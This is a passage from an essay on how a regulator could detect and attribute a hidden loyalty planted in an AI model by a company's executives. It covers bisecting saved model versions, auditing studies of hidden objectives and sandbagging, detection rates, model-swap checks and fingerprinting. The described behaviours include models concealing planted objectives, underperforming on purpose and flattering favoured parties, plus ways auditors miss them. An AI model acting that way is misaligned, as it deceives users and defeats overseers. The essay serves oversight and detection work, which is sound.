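Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve every change to the training data and every release, with a log of who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model was meant to behave. At this company, at least two people would then be logged as approving the March change. If the chief executive or head of research had overridden the rule, the override would also be logged, provided they could not edit the log.

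Investigators can use saved versions of the model to connect the behaviour to those names. Suppose the custodian has 60 daily versions from the spring, and investigators have found questions that bring out the loyalty. They test a version from the middle of the period. If it favours the chief executive, the change came earlier, and otherwise it came later. Each round halves the remaining days, so six rounds are enough to find the day. The investigators can then look up who changed the training data just before it. This assumes that the behaviour appeared quickly and stayed, but it may have built up over weeks.

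With a date, the regulator could also ask for only one week's messages between the people who approved the change and whoever instructed them, rather than the chief executive's entire correspondence. An innocent company would have less reason to refuse that request than Iraq had to refuse UNSCOM's searches of the president's guards.

Prosecutors routinely trace orders up a hierarchy, and unlike UNSCOM, they can offer a junior engineer leniency in return for testimony. The method would still fail if the chief executive gave the order in conversation and everyone present kept quiet. The regulator might then establish that the model had a hidden loyalty but be unable to prove who was responsible.

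### Testing the model itself

UN inspectors could test warhead fragments for traces of VX, but they couldn't examine the intact weapons because Iraq had destroyed them. A hidden loyalty has to stay in the model for as long as the executives want to benefit from it, so the regulator can examine the suspect model directly.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, trained it further to conceal this, and gave it to teams who did not know what they were looking for. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to access, since the teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could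 only send it questions. Four teams and one planted objective are too few to estimate a success rate, and later tests have gone less well.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by a group that included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, in which investigators faced opponents who were trying to mislead them. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, and three were honest but had harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives. The other team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which were which, and could question the models and examine their internal activity. It judged only one model correctly, missing one of the cheating models and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right.

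Retraining was the most promising technique. Training on a single worked example of a test question made every cheating model perform at its true level, but it also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove cheating. The false accusations matter to the regulator as much as the cheating the investigators missed, because investigators who are looking for deception can easily mistake a quirk for guilt, as Western governments did with Iraq's evasions.

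In a much larger trial, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not readily admit to. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent investigated each version repeatedly and submitted ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

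The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% of the time with its best tool, which used a second model to write many different passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools for reading the suspect model's internal workings did worse than this tool. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22%.

The agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through conversation. It did much better when a tool made the model write the user's side of the dialogue. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to ask about. On the models where this worked best, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

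In Lamerton and Roger's tests, auditors exposed a disloyal model only when they knew which politician it favoured. Knowing the circumstances in which it acted was not enough. The tests covered five ways of questioning the models, with 30 attempts for each combination of model and technique. When the auditors had the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most worked in far fewer. Models trained with smaller shares of planted data were exposed in about 3% of attempts at most.

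In the invented case the accusation names the suspected beneficiary, so the regulator would start from the more favourable position. It should also ask the same questions about the heads of rival companies, because a model that flatters every executive has no special loyalty to one. Lamerton and Roger made this comparison with auditors who knew both the politician and the trigger. The auditors' questions drew the disloyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. Without the comparison, they might have read too much into the 18%, since models not trained to be loyal sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme questions.

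In the 2025 game the team without inside access failed, but in the AuditBench trials the best tools only sent text to the model and read its replies. Even those tools had access that ordinary customers often lack, since they could feed the model unfinished text or make it write the user's lines. The successful teams of 2025 also had the training data, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments reading the data exposed planted examples that questioning the model had missed. If the regulator could demand only one thing from the company, it should probably ask for the post-training data rather than the right to examine the model's internals.

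Auditors could also compare saved versions of the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes ways to do this without having the training data or knowing what triggers the planted behaviour. One method measures how the weights changed and looks for inputs that strongly engage the change. Another feeds both versions ordinary text and averages the difference in their internal activity. Researchers have tested the two on different tasks with different measures of success, so it is unclear which is better. Commercial post-training also changes a model in thousands of legitimate ways, so comparing versions saved a day apart would give clearer results than comparing versions from the start and end of the process.

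A clean test result would reassure the regulator a little. In the opening section's example, someone gives an accusation a 10% chance of being true, and an inquiry finds nothing at 95 of 100 honest companies. If the tests caught 58% of hidden loyalties, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result would lower that 10% to about 4.7%. If they caught 22%, the rate for the hardest models, a clean result would lower it only to about 8.4%. The real detection rate could be lower, because a company's best engineers might hide a loyalty better than the researchers did, or higher, because an investigator with a named suspect might search better than an agent that didn't know what to look for.

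Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought verification effective if it caught a significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, the regulator would need to find a hidden loyalty before ministries came to depend on the model, so it would do well to repeat the tests on every major version. It does not need to prove that no loyalty exists, which is the task that defeated the inspectors in Iraq.

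### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

All of these tests fail if the company gives the auditors a model without the hidden loyalty and sells customers one that has it. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with cars that polluted less during the test than on the road, and an AI company can swap models more easily than a carmaker can swap engines.

Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that reported false answers from small classifiers, and their results suggest that such a substitution is hard to detect from answers alone. They scored their detection program by how often it would rank a falsified answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the reported answers, the program scored about 0.5 however many it saw. Adding the classifier's raw numerical score raised this by 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output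 added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, for an average of roughly 0.7.

Internal access was therefore necessary, but even with it the program was, on average, wrong much of the time. The classifiers were tiny, taking in five numbers and answering only yes or no. That gives a detector almost nothing to work with, so an auditor who reads whole paragraphs from a language model may do better without internal access. The program had also learned from labelled examples of falsified answers, which no regulator would have for a real company.

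The same weakness appeared in Goyal and colleagues' experiment on lies told by language models. With full access and the most data, their detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. More internal access sometimes made the detectors worse at recognising new kinds of lies. A detector that works on a loyalty planted by a researcher might fail on one planted by an executive.

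Banerjee and Aarne recommend fingerprinting the approved version of a model and checking regularly that the version serving customers has the same fingerprint. Ideally the result would come through a channel built into the hardware, because otherwise the auditors would have to trust the company's software to report on itself. The method does not work during training, because the weights change constantly.

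The auditors would need to fingerprint the system prompt as well as the weights. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company places before each customer's conversation, and changing it can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

The regulator can also buy access under an ordinary customer's name, which requires no cooperation from the company. It can then put the same questions to that model and to the audited copy, and ask the company to explain any consistent difference. This works only if some questions touch on the subjects that bring out the loyalty, so the December tip would be useful again here. The UN inspectors could not check Iraq's declarations by becoming its customers.

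### Why an innocent company might refuse

Almost everything the regulator wants to copy is also what a competitor would most like to steal. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. An honest AI company could refuse to hand over its post-training data for the same reason. If most honest companies would refuse, a refusal is weak evidence of a hidden loyalty, just as a locked gate at one of Saddam Hussein's palaces was weak evidence of hidden weapons.

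The regulator can make a refusal more informative by asking for less. It needs to know whether anyone taught this model to favour the chief executive, not how the company trains its models, and a search for training examples that mention him would reveal few of the company's methods. The custodian's copies could stay encrypted until a judge ordered them opened, with the court holding the key so that the executives could not destroy it.

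Brundage and colleagues suggest having a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest having an AI system read material too secret to share and give the auditors a summary or analysis. In the invented case, another developer would have to supply that system.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to share full reports with the company's board and executives, and sometimes with regulators, while the public sees a shortened version. They want companies to be able to correct factual errors. These practices are sensible when the company's leaders are not under suspicion. In this case, an early draft would show the chief executive which records the investigators had found and possibly who had talked to them. He should be able to respond, but only after the investigators have secured their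 copies of the records and interviewed the engineers.
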